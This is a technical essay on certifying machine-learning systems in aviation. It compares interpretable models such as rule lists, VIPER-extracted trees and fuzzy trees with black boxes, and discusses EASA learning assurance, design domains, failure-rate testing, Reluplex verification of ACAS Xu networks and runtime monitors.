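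An imitation can also match every output of the original model while relying on different factors. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal record, which correlate with race in her data. An imitation could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly well from race, and a defendant would then read that race had decided the outcome, although the original model never used it.

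This premise holds for explanations that imitate a whole model, but not for all explanations, because an explanation can be incomplete and still be true. A crew learns very little about how a diversion assistant works from the statement "The ranking used the 13:20 weather report", but the statement isn't an approximation and may be entirely correct.

The case for readable models rests on the disputed premise that they need not be less accurate. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, but she claims only that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful quantities. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the models to find faults in the data, then correcting those faults.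 In one Florida county, a three-rule list predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors.

She offers a theoretical reason to expect this. A finite dataset usually allows a large set of models with nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the *Rashomon set*, and a large and varied set probably contains a readable one. That is a good reason to look for such a model, but it does not guarantee that one exists. The accuracy is also an average, so two models that differ by half a per cent overall could differ greatly in the rare cases that cause accidents.

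Rudin also assumes that the stakes justify the extra expert time and harder computation that readable models require, because she considers a flawed model worse. Aviation can probably accept that extra work more easily than most industries, since its certification is already slow and expensive.

Finally, a readable model helps people who have information the model lacks, such as the crew with the storm report. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this. A list of inputs would reveal the omission even for a black box, but a readable model would also show how much weight the other factors carry, which a judge needs to know to adjust the result sensibly.

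### Rule lists, trees and sums

A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no tests that ends in an output. A rule list is simpler because its tests come in a single sequence. A rule list for unstable approaches might read: if the aircraft is more than 15 knots too fast at 1,000 feet, warn; otherwise, if it has a tailwind and is descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute, warn; otherwise, do not warn.

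An algorithm called CORELS learns such lists from data by finding the one that minimises

> share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The developer chooses λ, the amount of extra error to accept in exchange for making the list one rule shorter. With 10,000 recorded approaches and λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it corrects errors on at least 100 of them. A rule that caught only 40 approaches would be removed, even if all 40 were very dangerous. Aviation developers should therefore weight errors by severity before they shorten a model.

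Older decision-tree algorithms add conditions one at a time without searching for the best overall combination. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do as well, so a tree may be unreadable only because the search was poor.

An additive model calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up. *Explainable boosting machines*, a modern version, also allow contributions from pairs of inputs. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) gives their form as

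> expected output = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(zᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where β₀ is a constant, the z's are the inputs and each f is a curve or surface learned from data. To predict the fuel for a flight, β₀ might be 2,400 kg. The headwind curve adds 180 kg, the weight curve adds 90 kg, and the joint term for altitude and temperature subtracts 20 kg, which gives 2,650 kg. Engineers can plot each curve and look for shapes that physics rules out, such as fuel use that falls as the headwind rises. The wind-farm paper proposes training the full model first and then letting experts remove or add terms, and accepts that the result may be less accurate.

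### Rules in an engineer's vocabulary

Engineers have written knowledge-based systems by hand since the 1970s. Newer systems keep the engineer's terms but learn some of the rules or thresholds. Many use *fuzzy* rules, in which a reading can belong to several categories at once. A temperature might count as 0.7 "high" and 0.3 "medium", and each rule affects the output in proportion to how well the reading fits its conditions.

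*A Fuzzy-Enhanced Explainable AI Framework for Flight Continuous Descent Operations Classification* (2025) applies such rules to descents meant to avoid level flight. It uses three features, each with three categories. Direction, for example, can be "straight", "moderate" or "complex". The developers set the categories partly from Shapley values, a post-hoc measure of how much each input contributes to an output. They report that the finished rules agree with those values, but this is weak confirmation because the values helped shape the rules.

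Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits the data. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) describe two approaches in *Explainable AI*. Genetic programming builds equations by combining simple operations, while sparse regression looks for the fewest terms from a prepared library that still describe the system. Developers can also build in known physics, such as conservation of energy. An engineer can check the resulting equation's units and work out its output at extreme values, which is impractical for a model with a million weights.

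### Extracting a readable policy from a network

Sometimes a neural network learns a task well and a tree trained directly on it does badly. Developers can then use the network as a teacher. The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed for *policies*, models that choose an action in each situation, or state. It works as follows:

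1. Developers train a network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. The network supplies a score Q(s, a) for the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s.
2. They run the network and record the states it reaches and the action it chooses in each.
3. They give each state a weight, V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), which is the difference between the reward expected under the network's policy and the reward after the worst possible action. States where a mistake would cost a lot appear more often in the training data.
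4. They train a decision tree on the weighted data.
5. They run the tree, record the states that *it* reaches, label them with the network's choices, add them to the data and train a new tree. After many rounds they keep the best one.

Running the tree in step 5 matters because the tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would never have visited. The weights make the trees smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (counting both tests and end points) for a perfect score, while an earlier method without the weights needed 7,967. Three nodes were enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. A simulated running robot needed 9,757 nodes, and its tree still scored about 4 per cent less than the network.

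*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible. Developers can also avoid converting a neural network into a tree by training the tree directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does this on control tasks and reports an average of 50.5 nodes after pruning.

Converting a network into a decision tree can introduce errors. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree that played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in testing, but a mathematical check revealed a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. The network did not fail from that position, though they could not say whether it had faults elsewhere. They traced the tree's fault to one bad decision and, because the tree was readable, could repair it by hand by adding a node.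 They then repeated the check and found no other failure.

### Measuring readability and agreement

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Count the rules, nodes or parameters | Variables that mean nothing to the reader |
| Prediction by hand | Have engineers work out the model's outputs without running it | Engineers who guess correctly from knowledge of the subject |
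| Agreement | Compare the outputs with those of the original model | How serious the differences are, and errors that both models share |

A model's size is easy to count, but the count alone doesn't show how readable the model is. Rudin cites research finding that people can keep seven items in mind at once, give or take two. A 769-node tree far exceeds that, but if it is well balanced, each output depends on only about nine tests. An investigator could retrace one decision in a minute, though no one could hold the whole policy in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the similar point that a person cannot work through the rules of VIPER's deeper trees, even though a computer can always list them.

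The most direct way to measure interpretability is to have people predict a model's outputs by hand. An applicant could give 20 engineers the printed model and 50 inputs each, then count how many outputs they predict correctly within a time limit. Half of the inputs should be ones where the model's output would surprise an expert. Otherwise the engineers could score well by guessing what a sensible model would do, without reading the printed one.

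Agreement is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose engineers extract a decision tree from a drone's collision-avoidance network, which either reports that the drone is clear of conflict or gives a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tree and the network agree in 98 per cent of 10,000 test states and differ in the other 200. If all 200 involve distant traffic, where the tree gives a weak turn and the network gives none, a drone following the tree makes some unnecessary turns.

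If 300 of the 10,000 states are close encounters and all 200 differences fall among them, overall agreement is still 98 per cent, but agreement in close encounters is only 33 per cent. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which studies this family of systems, warns that a wrong advisory could steer an aircraft towards the intruder.

Bastani and colleagues prove that a policy can agree with the best one almost everywhere and still perform far worse than a policy that rarely agrees with it. In their example, the best policy walks left along a corridor and turns down at one point to collect a large reward. A policy that always walks left differs from it only at that point but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but finds a reward nearly as large at the other end.

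A useful requirement would therefore set a separate limit for each severity class and have engineers review every difference in the dangerous classes. An applicant would need 2,995 representative close encounters with no differences to show with 95 per cent confidence that the models differ in fewer than one such encounter in 1,000. Reviewers should also check whether each output was safe, because the network may be wrong in some of the 200 states, and both models may be wrong in some of the other 9,800.

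How much the tree's agreement with the network matters depends on which model controls the aircraft. If the tree replaces the network, the tree's own record at avoiding collisions matters most. If the network stays in control and engineers use the tree only to understand the network, the tree is a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's objection applies in full.

### What readability costs in aerospace tasks

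*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many more flights a jet engine can make before it fails. The data come from a simulation of 99 engines, all run to failure. For each flight, the model takes the average cruise readings of 13 sensors. One layer of rules estimates the health of components such as the high-pressure compressor. Further layers use these estimates to calculate the damage to each of the engine's two shafts, and the last layer converts that damage into remaining life.

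The table compares typical errors in flights, calculated as the root of the mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily.

| Model | Parameters | Typical error (flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy tree, all fault types | 333 | 11.51 |
| Fuzzy tree, engines with several faults | 333 | 8.44 |
| Small neural network | 10,631 | 8.20 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 169,401 | 7.31 |
| Convolutional network A | 1,030,000 | 12.5 |
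| Convolutional network B | 4,089,465 | 6.24 |

The readable model is far smaller than the others and its error falls within their range, though the best network's error across all faults is little more than half as large. This comparison can't settle whether readable models are as accurate as opaque ones, because Henry and colleagues took the opaque models' results from earlier publications, which used different engines, inputs and test splits. They also capped the remaining life that their model had to predict, which lowers its error.

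Their comparison of two versions of their own tree is more informative. In the main version, the component layers must match the simulator's true component health, and training to predict remaining life cannot alter them. When the researchers let that training change the damage layer, the average error on engines with several faults fell from 8.07 to 6.78 flights. In a paired analysis of 11 engines, the difference was larger, at 2.14 flights (95 per cent interval 1.13 to 3.34). But a number labelled "compressor damage" no longer had to represent compressor damage. Both versions have short rules and familiar labels, so counting rules would not distinguish them, but an engineer can rely on the labels only in the less accurate version.

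*Pilot selection in the era of Virtual reality* (2025) distinguishes novice from expert pilots by their eye movements and control inputs. A decision tree with five variables classified 88.9 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 93.3 per cent for the best opaque model, a support vector machine. That difference would be two people in a group of 45. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which tests Rudin's claim directly, a black box also slightly outperformed a readable additive model. Its chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one was 0.917, compared with 0.900 for the additive model. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations keeps the accuracy and loses little of what the readable model would have shown.

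These results are evidence that readable models are not always as accurate as less readable ones, though most of the losses are modest. They are also of little use for judging safety, because average accuracy does not show which cases the extra errors fall on. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), on weather-satellite images, suggests weighing a lower average accuracy against a lower risk of catastrophic errors. A readable model that makes slightly more errors, but no severe ones, could be safer.

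Some researchers assume a trade-off between readability and performance without measuring it. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, 2025) note that simple models may lack the predictive power of deep networks, and train a network to steer one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. At each step, the network can turn the aircraft five degrees left or right, or keep it flying straight. The layer sizes they give imply about 17,800 parameters. A few lines of geometry might well steer the aircraft equally well, but they did not train a readable model for comparison.

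Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. An aviation authority could adopt this rule without banning black boxes. It would have to check that the applicant had seriously tried to build an accurate readable model, since a company that prefers its black box has little reason to do so.

### Where readable models reach their limits

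Images are the hardest case because a decision tree needs meaningful inputs, and the brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin proposes a network with a *prototype layer*. During training, the network picks out typical parts of the training images, such as the head of a blue jay. It then classifies a new image by adding up how closely its parts resemble these prototypes. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original networks.

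For a runway detector, such a network could show that part of the camera image resembled a stored picture of threshold markings. An engineer could read that last step, but the layers that calculate the resemblance would be as opaque as before. If the detector matched a row of parked lorries to the threshold markings, the engineer could see the mistake but not its cause.

Developers can also turn the image into meaningful measurements and give those to an additive model, as *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* does to find storm tops that rise above the surrounding cloud. This takes considerable work for each application, and the final model can use only what the developers thought to measure.

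A readable model can also contain a wrong rule, as did the 737 MAX's MCAS, which used no machine learning. Reading the model helps only if the reader can recognise the rule as wrong. Rudin describes a medical network that used the word "portable" on X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and nothing about the patient's body. Any doctor who saw that rule written down would reject it. The pilot-selection tree is harder to judge because one of its variables, ground speed one second before landing, may separate experts from novices in this group without predicting which applicants will become good pilots.

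Missing rules are even harder to notice. The engine model has a sensible, readable rule that a failed low-pressure shaft means no remaining life. When the researchers left fan-only faults out of the training data, however, the typical error on those engines rose to 19.59 flights, compared with roughly 10 to 13 for most other faults. The estimated damage rose only part of the way as the fan wore out, so the model predicted too much remaining life. Henry and colleagues consider this failure legible because the damage estimate visibly levels off. But a mechanic who did not already know about the fan could mistake the same estimate for a sign of moderate damage. The researchers' separate test of all 286 combinations of three sensors was a better safeguard, because it showed that none could reliably isolate the fan's condition at cruise.

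### Reading the inside of a neural network

Some researchers try to understand networks as they are. *Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool that extracts rules from the values of individual neurons. One of its test cases is a collision-avoidance network for drones, with seven inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The tool searches for conditions on the third layer that lead to each advisory. For example, a rule might be that the output is "strong left" whenever neuron 12 is below 0.3 and neuron 31 is above 1.1.

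This gives a certifier a precise statement about part of the network, and formal verification may be able to prove that statement for every input that meets the condition. But neuron 12 has no agreed meaning, so an engineer cannot tell from the rule which encounters it covers or whether a left turn is the correct response to them.

Networks sometimes form internal quantities that people recognise. Vinuesa and colleagues describe an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. When the input is video of a swinging pendulum, these numbers can correspond to the pendulum's angle and speed, and symbolic regression can then recover an equation of motion from them. However, a view of an airport in rain involves many more quantities than the two that describe a pendulum. They also warn that explanations can create a false sense of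 understanding, and call for tests of whether explanations are faithful and stable.

Researchers can test a claim about a neuron by changing its value and checking whether the output changes as predicted. If a runway detector depended on a neuron that responds to the horizon, the certifier would know to order tests in hilly terrain. Such a finding can expose a fault but cannot rule out others, because the rest of the network may contain mechanisms that nobody has looked for. The analysis also applies only to the version examined, since retraining can move the same function to different neurons.

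## The case for judging a system by its demonstrated behaviour

An examiner can test what a system does without understanding how it works, so the same kinds of evidence apply to a rule list, a neural network and a pilot. European rules are also mainly about behaviour. Vidot and colleagues summarise them as a requirement that avionic systems safely perform their intended function in all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. A model that steers an aircraft towards a hill fails that requirement and one that reliably avoids hills meets it, whether or not people can read the model.

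Aviation already relies on people, structures and software that nobody fully understands. Examiners license pilots after watching them fly and handle failures in a simulator. Engineers determine how long a wing will last partly by loading a test wing repeatedly until it cracks. Even software without machine learning can be too large to understand in full. ACAS X, a newer family of airborne collision-avoidance systems, selects its advice from tables that engineers compute in advance by solving an optimisation problem. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, takes up more than 2 gigabytes, or about 500 million numbers at four bytes each. An engineer can look up any entry but cannot take in the whole table, so the developers tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

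The comparison with pilots is imperfect because examiners know roughly how people fail. A candidate who lands well in rain at ten airports will probably land well at an eleventh, but a network might fail there because the grass is a different colour. Since a test flight shows less about a network than about a person, supporters of this approach have to ask for disciplined development, a stated domain of use, statistical tests, mathematical proof where it is feasible, and a separate means of containing failures, as well as a good score.

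EASA's guidance allows for this position. One of its four building blocks addresses the risk that remains when applicants cannot examine a system's inner workings well enough to meet all the other objectives.

### Learning assurance

EASA uses the term *learning assurance* for the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The learned component must then meet its requirements, perform well on new inputs, and stay stable when those inputs vary slightly.

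Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They break requirements down into smaller parts on the way down, build the parts at the bottom, and check them against the requirements on the way up. EASA's process for learned components looks like a W because it has a second descent and ascent in the middle. For a runway detector, the steps would run as follows:

1. Engineers write the requirements, including those for the data: its origin, accuracy, labelling and coverage.
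2. They collect, label and clean the images, then divide them into three sets.
3. Before training, they choose the type of model and the training algorithm, and set acceptable levels of error and stability.
4. They train the model and check it on images it has not seen.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check it again, since the conversion can change its outputs.
6. They verify the finished component against the requirements from step 1.

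Developers use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to choose between versions, and they use the test set for neither. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in either of the others. This rule is too weak for video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but nearly the same picture. A developer who scattered the frames of one landing across all three sets would comply with the wording and still get a misleadingly high score. It is safer to keep whole flights, and preferably whole airports, out of training.

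Applicants also have to show that the data are complete and representative. One method EASA describes for checking completeness is to divide the range of each operating parameter into intervals and count the data points in every combination. With ten intervals each, five parameters give 100,000 combinations and ten give 10 billion, which is more than any developer will fill with real flights. Data are representative if they follow the same distribution as the conditions in service. The two aims conflict, because a dataset that matches ordinary traffic has very few examples of the rare conditions needed for completeness. EASA accepts synthetic data to fill gaps, but ideally the test set would come from real operations.

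The development process provides only indirect evidence. A developer can follow every step and still produce a poor detector, just as a well-run software project can produce a bad program. The process makes certain mistakes less likely and creates records that an authority can inspect, but it doesn't measure how often the detector fails.

### Specifying the operational design domain

Test results mean little without a statement of the conditions they apply to. EASA asks for two such statements. The *operational domain* defines the conditions for the whole system, such as altitude and weather. The *operational design domain* defines them for the learned component and adds details that matter only to that component, such as the blur that vibration causes in a camera image. It guides data collection before approval and input monitoring afterwards.

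EASA says what these domains should achieve but not how to write one. At DLR, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose a table format and try it on pyCASX, a collision-avoidance program modelled on ACAS X. PyCASX uses neural networks to compress the tables, with one part for vertical advice and another for horizontal. Every row of a domain table gives an attribute, its permitted range or value, and whether the domain includes or excludes it. These are some of the rows:

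| Attribute | Whole system | Network for vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Replaced by the difference between the aircraft: −10,000 to 10,000 ft |
| Vertical speed of each aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | The same |
| Climb or descent rate the aircraft must be able to reach | At least 2,000 ft/min | The same |
| Adverse weather | Excluded | Not listed |
| Error in the GPS position | Not listed | None |
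| Pilot's reaction time | Not listed | 0 seconds |

The first row shows how engineers get from one domain to the other. The vertical network uses the height difference between two aircraft, not their absolute altitudes. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network looks at most 60 seconds ahead. Two aircraft can close a height difference of at most 10,000 feet in that time, so a larger difference cannot lead to a collision within those 60 seconds.

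The last row is a serious gap. Airline crews have about five seconds to respond to a collision warning, and in that time those two aircraft would close by more than 800 feet. Werner and colleagues took the figure of zero from earlier research on these networks. Stating it in the table at least lets a reviewer object to an assumption that might go unnoticed if it appeared only in the training code.

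They compare their work with a domain for the same task from MLEAP, an EU-funded project on approving machine learning. The MLEAP domain lists six attributes. They count 16 in their own horizontal domain, although their table has 18 rows. Extra attributes are useful if they keep unsuitable data out. The MLEAP list doesn't specify the type of aircraft, for example, so a developer could train on helicopters and still comply with it, and a monitor built from it would not flag one in service.

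The pyCASX domains are not yet a complete basis for statistical claims. EASA wants the distribution of each parameter as well as its range, but Werner and colleagues could give distributions only for attributes with a single fixed value, because the others depend on data not yet collected. Their format also cannot express a range that depends on another attribute, such as a speed limit that applies only under one set of flight rules, so it would allow every speed under every rule, including combinations that never occur.

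### How many hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently from hour to hour. The probability of no failures in n hours is then e^(−λn). An applicant who has seen no failures in that time can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have made that result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

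For large aeroplanes, the usual limits are about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a failure with major effects, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

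A single failure raises the first requirement from 300,000 hours to about 474,000. Retraining the network produces a new system, so strictly speaking, the count starts again from zero. Simulated hours are much cheaper, but they are evidence only to the extent that the simulator reproduces whatever makes the system fail.

Testing alone can therefore support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, though it is expensive, but not 10⁻⁹. EASA's initial ceiling for learned components is level C, which normally corresponds to major failures, so it is close to the point where testing becomes unaffordable. EASA gives a different reason for the ceiling, but based on these failure rates, more test flying probably will not raise it much.

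This limit also applies to conventional flight-control software. Authorities approve it without first flying it for 3 billion hours, relying instead on its development process, its traceable code and the redundancy around it. Learned components lack traceable code, so authorities have to rely more on the other evidence.

An overall failure rate can also hide a weakness in rare conditions. If a runway detector encounters low sun on a wet runway in one flight hour out of 10,000, a record of 300,000 hours without a failure includes only about 30 hours in those conditions. Those 30 hours show only that the failure rate there is below about one per ten hours. The detector could be useless in low sun and still have a fair chance of a clean record if the crew landed by other means on those days. Applicants should report results separately for each difficult condition and arrange extra tests for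 those with few hours of data.

The independence of test images is just as easy to overstate. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 3,600 in a two-minute approach, but they all show the same runway in the same light, so for most purposes they count as one test.

Researchers have also derived *generalisation bounds*, which limit how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on the data already seen. The general form that Vidot and colleagues give is

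> Pr(|r − r̂| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where r is the true error, r̂ is the measured error, ε is the permitted gap and δ is the chance that the bound does not hold. The gap shrinks with more data and usually grows with the complexity of the model. In the simplest case, a finished model gets 1 per cent of 10,000 independent test images wrong. A standard inequality then puts its true error below about 2.4 per cent, with δ at 5 per cent. Such a figure is useful for deciding how much margin to add to a requirement, but it is thousands of times larger than 10⁻⁵, and it is an average over all inputs.

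EASA wants applicants to turn measures like these into failure probabilities for the safety assessment. Applicants define how the component can fail, choose a metric for each type of failure, add a margin for the generalisation gap, and look for parts of the domain where errors cluster. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to probability in safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

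### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Formal verification can cover every input in a stated range, including those between test points. The best-known aviation example is the verification of the neural networks that researchers trained to replace the ACAS Xu table, which was too large to store easily on certified avionics hardware.

ACAS Xu takes seven quantities as input: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, both speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The developers divided the last two into steps and trained a separate network for each combination, 45 in all. Each network takes the other five quantities and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,300 parameters,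 and all 45 together take up less than 3 megabytes.

The units make proof difficult. Each is a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If an engineer knew which units were passing their numbers on, the rest of the network would be simple linear arithmetic. But 300 units, each on or off, allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

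The Reluplex program looks for an input that violates a property. It first solves the linear equations while letting units hold inconsistent values, then repairs those units one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit on and one with it off, only after that unit has needed five repairs. On these networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled the rest. A violating input gives engineers a concrete example to study, and if the program shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the stated range.

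Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
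| With a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |
| Advice is consistent within a given region (three properties) | 1 each | Proved |

In the second row, the networks tended to repeat their previous advisory. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, so the property was stricter than the system needed. The violation after "weak left" was a real disagreement with the original table, which simulations had also revealed, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A proof shows only that a system satisfies the property as written, and that property can be wrong, as the requirements for MCAS were.

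The results were impressive for 2017 but not enough for certification. Checking the first property alone took more than four and a half days of computing. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and checked the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee correct answers. Their proofs also covered the advice, not collisions. To show that aircraft stay apart, an analysis has to include how they move after the pilot or autopilot follows the advice.

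Later researchers worked on several of these gaps. *DeepSafe* (2017) used Reluplex to check that small changes to an input leave the advice unchanged. In the original tests, shifts of 0.025 in the network's units around one sample encounter never changed the advice, but a shift of 0.05 could. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses a logic for systems in which software controls continuous motion, the kind of tool needed for a proof about collisions.

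Werner and colleagues describe a more practical approach, the *Safety Net*, which pairs the networks with sparse lookup tables to make the compression lossless. The original table is finite, so engineers can check the networks against every entry and store a correction wherever they differ. This long but simple comparison replaces a difficult proof about the networks. The method works only where a trusted table already exists, and it reproduces any errors in that table. A runway detector has no such table, and nobody has formally defined a runway in terms of pixels, so there is no specification to verify the detector against.

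### Monitors and fallbacks

If neither tests nor proofs can show that a network is safe enough, engineers can limit what happens when it fails. A *runtime monitor* checks the network's inputs or outputs during operation. When it finds a problem, a simpler system or a person takes over.

EASA expects applicants to monitor for data outside the design domain and to keep the operation safe when they appear. The check is fairly easy when the inputs are a few numbers. For example, a monitor for the pyCASX vertical network could reject any height difference above 10,000 feet. Checking images is much harder, because an unfamiliar picture can have ordinary brightness and contrast. Developers can train a second model to recognise unfamiliar images, but they need evidence for that model too.

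Checking the inputs doesn't catch mistakes the network makes inside its domain. To catch those, the monitor needs another source of information to check the output against. It could compare the detector's runway position with a position from satellite navigation and a map, and hand over to a conventional landing aid if the two differ by more than 30 metres. Engineers can specify, code and trace that comparison in the ordinary way, even though the detector remains opaque.

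The arithmetic explains the appeal. Say that the network fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, and the fallback fails on one takeover in 10,000. Dangerous failures then occur at a rate of

> 10⁻⁴ × (1/1,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

By the rule above, an applicant could support these figures with 30,000 failure-free hours for the network, 3,000 failures, all of which the monitor catches, and 30,000 successful takeovers. A direct test of the complete system would need about 27 million hours. We can be at least 85 per cent confident that all three bounds hold, so a careful applicant would test somewhat more. Most of the 3,000 failures used to test the monitor would have to be artificial, and they are good evidence only if they resemble real ones.

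Multiplying the figures also assumes that the parts fail independently, which is the least trustworthy assumption. Fog can hide the runway from both the detector and any monitor that uses the same image. If one network failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the monitor, the rate of dangerous failures is at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, however reliable the monitor is the rest of the time. A monitor should therefore use different sensors and a different method from the network it checks.

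Monitors also have drawbacks. Crews may learn to ignore one that trips on every tenth approach. If the fallback is for a pilot to take over, the handover may come at a bad moment and without much context. Some functions have no simpler alternative. A conventional landing aid can replace a runway detector at a large airport, but an operator may have bought the detector because the small airfield it uses has no such aid. The safe fallback there is to abandon the landing, which works as long as the aircraft has enough fuel to go elsewhere.

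### Trust by performance and trust by understanding

Vinuesa and colleagues contrast "trust by performance", in which certification relies on performance alone, with "trust by understanding", which adds explanations. They fault the first for limited knowledge of where the results stop being valid, little understanding of how the system fails, unknown biases, and difficulty in deciding who is liable. They compare explanation to a structural inspection, which reveals a crack before the part breaks.

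They propose that engineers check explanations against known physics, watch how the explanations change in extreme or unfamiliar conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. They argue that a model is more likely to cope with conditions outside its data if it relies on the right mechanisms. For example, a detector might identify runways by the row of parked aircraft beside them. Tests at large airports might never reveal this flaw, but an explanation that highlighted the aircraft could.

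Supporters of performance evidence have good answers to most of the points listed. A design domain defines where the results are valid, and a monitor detects at least some departures from it. Reluplex found a specific failure of an ACAS Xu network without explaining how the network works. Liability depends mostly on who approved the system, for what use, and what it did during the incident. Recorded inputs let investigators rerun the network and see whether it repeats the error, though they may still be unable to explain why.

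Those who favour judging a system by its demonstrated behaviour can also point out that Vinuesa and colleagues keep performance tests in their own scheme and accept that explanations can mislead. The Vinuesa paper makes an argument and reports no experiment in which explanations caught faults that a good test programme missed.

Unknown biases are harder to dismiss. Learning assurance looks for gaps in the attributes somebody listed, and a bias nobody thought of appears in neither the design domain nor the test plan. If the training and test images share the bias, the test score will look excellent. It helps to use data from a different source, such as images that another organisation took at other airports, but these can share the bias too. A monitor with separate sensors helps more, because it can catch the resulting error even if nobody foresaw the cause.

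Explanations seem most useful here as a source of ideas for tests. If an explanation highlights the parked aircraft, an engineer can photograph the same runway with an empty apron and check whether the detector still works. The test answers that question even if the explanation was misleading. A wrong explanation is more harmful when it is reassuring, because it could lead the engineers to skip the test. If it only raises a false suspicion, they lose an afternoon of flying.

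Researchers could measure whether explanations are useful enough to include in certification. They could plant known biases in a set of networks and give the networks to two groups of engineers with equal time and money. Both groups would have tests, but only one would also have explanation tools. If that group found clearly more of the biases, the case for relying on performance evidence alone would be much weaker, at least for systems without an independent monitor.

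## How regulators combine the three requirements

Regulators have acted without waiting for an experiment of that kind. EASA asks applicants for evidence of performance and for explanations, and treats both as contributions to trustworthiness, the aim of its framework. EASA's first AI roadmap made explainability one of four "building blocks". Explainability has since become less prominent, and the agency now divides it between two broader blocks, one about how engineers develop the model and one about the people who work with it. Interpretability has no block of its own.

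EASA's list of reasons for wanting explanations also separates trustworthiness from trust. The first reason it gives for developers, authorities and investigators is developing the system's trustworthiness, while the first for end users is building trust. If engineers learn from an explanation that a runway detector relies on parked aircraft, they can retrain it. A pilot who reads an explanation in flight can't change the system, but can better judge when to rely on it.

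### The four building blocks

In the first block, trustworthiness analysis, the applicant describes what the system does, for whom, and at which AI level, then assesses safety, information security and ethics. Aviation law already requires the first two assessments, and EASA adds guidance on what AI changes in them. The ethics assessment comes from European Commission guidelines, whose seven headings include transparency, technical robustness, privacy and accountability.

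AI assurance covers the learned component itself. It includes learning assurance, explainability for engineers, authorities and investigators, and the recording of data in service.

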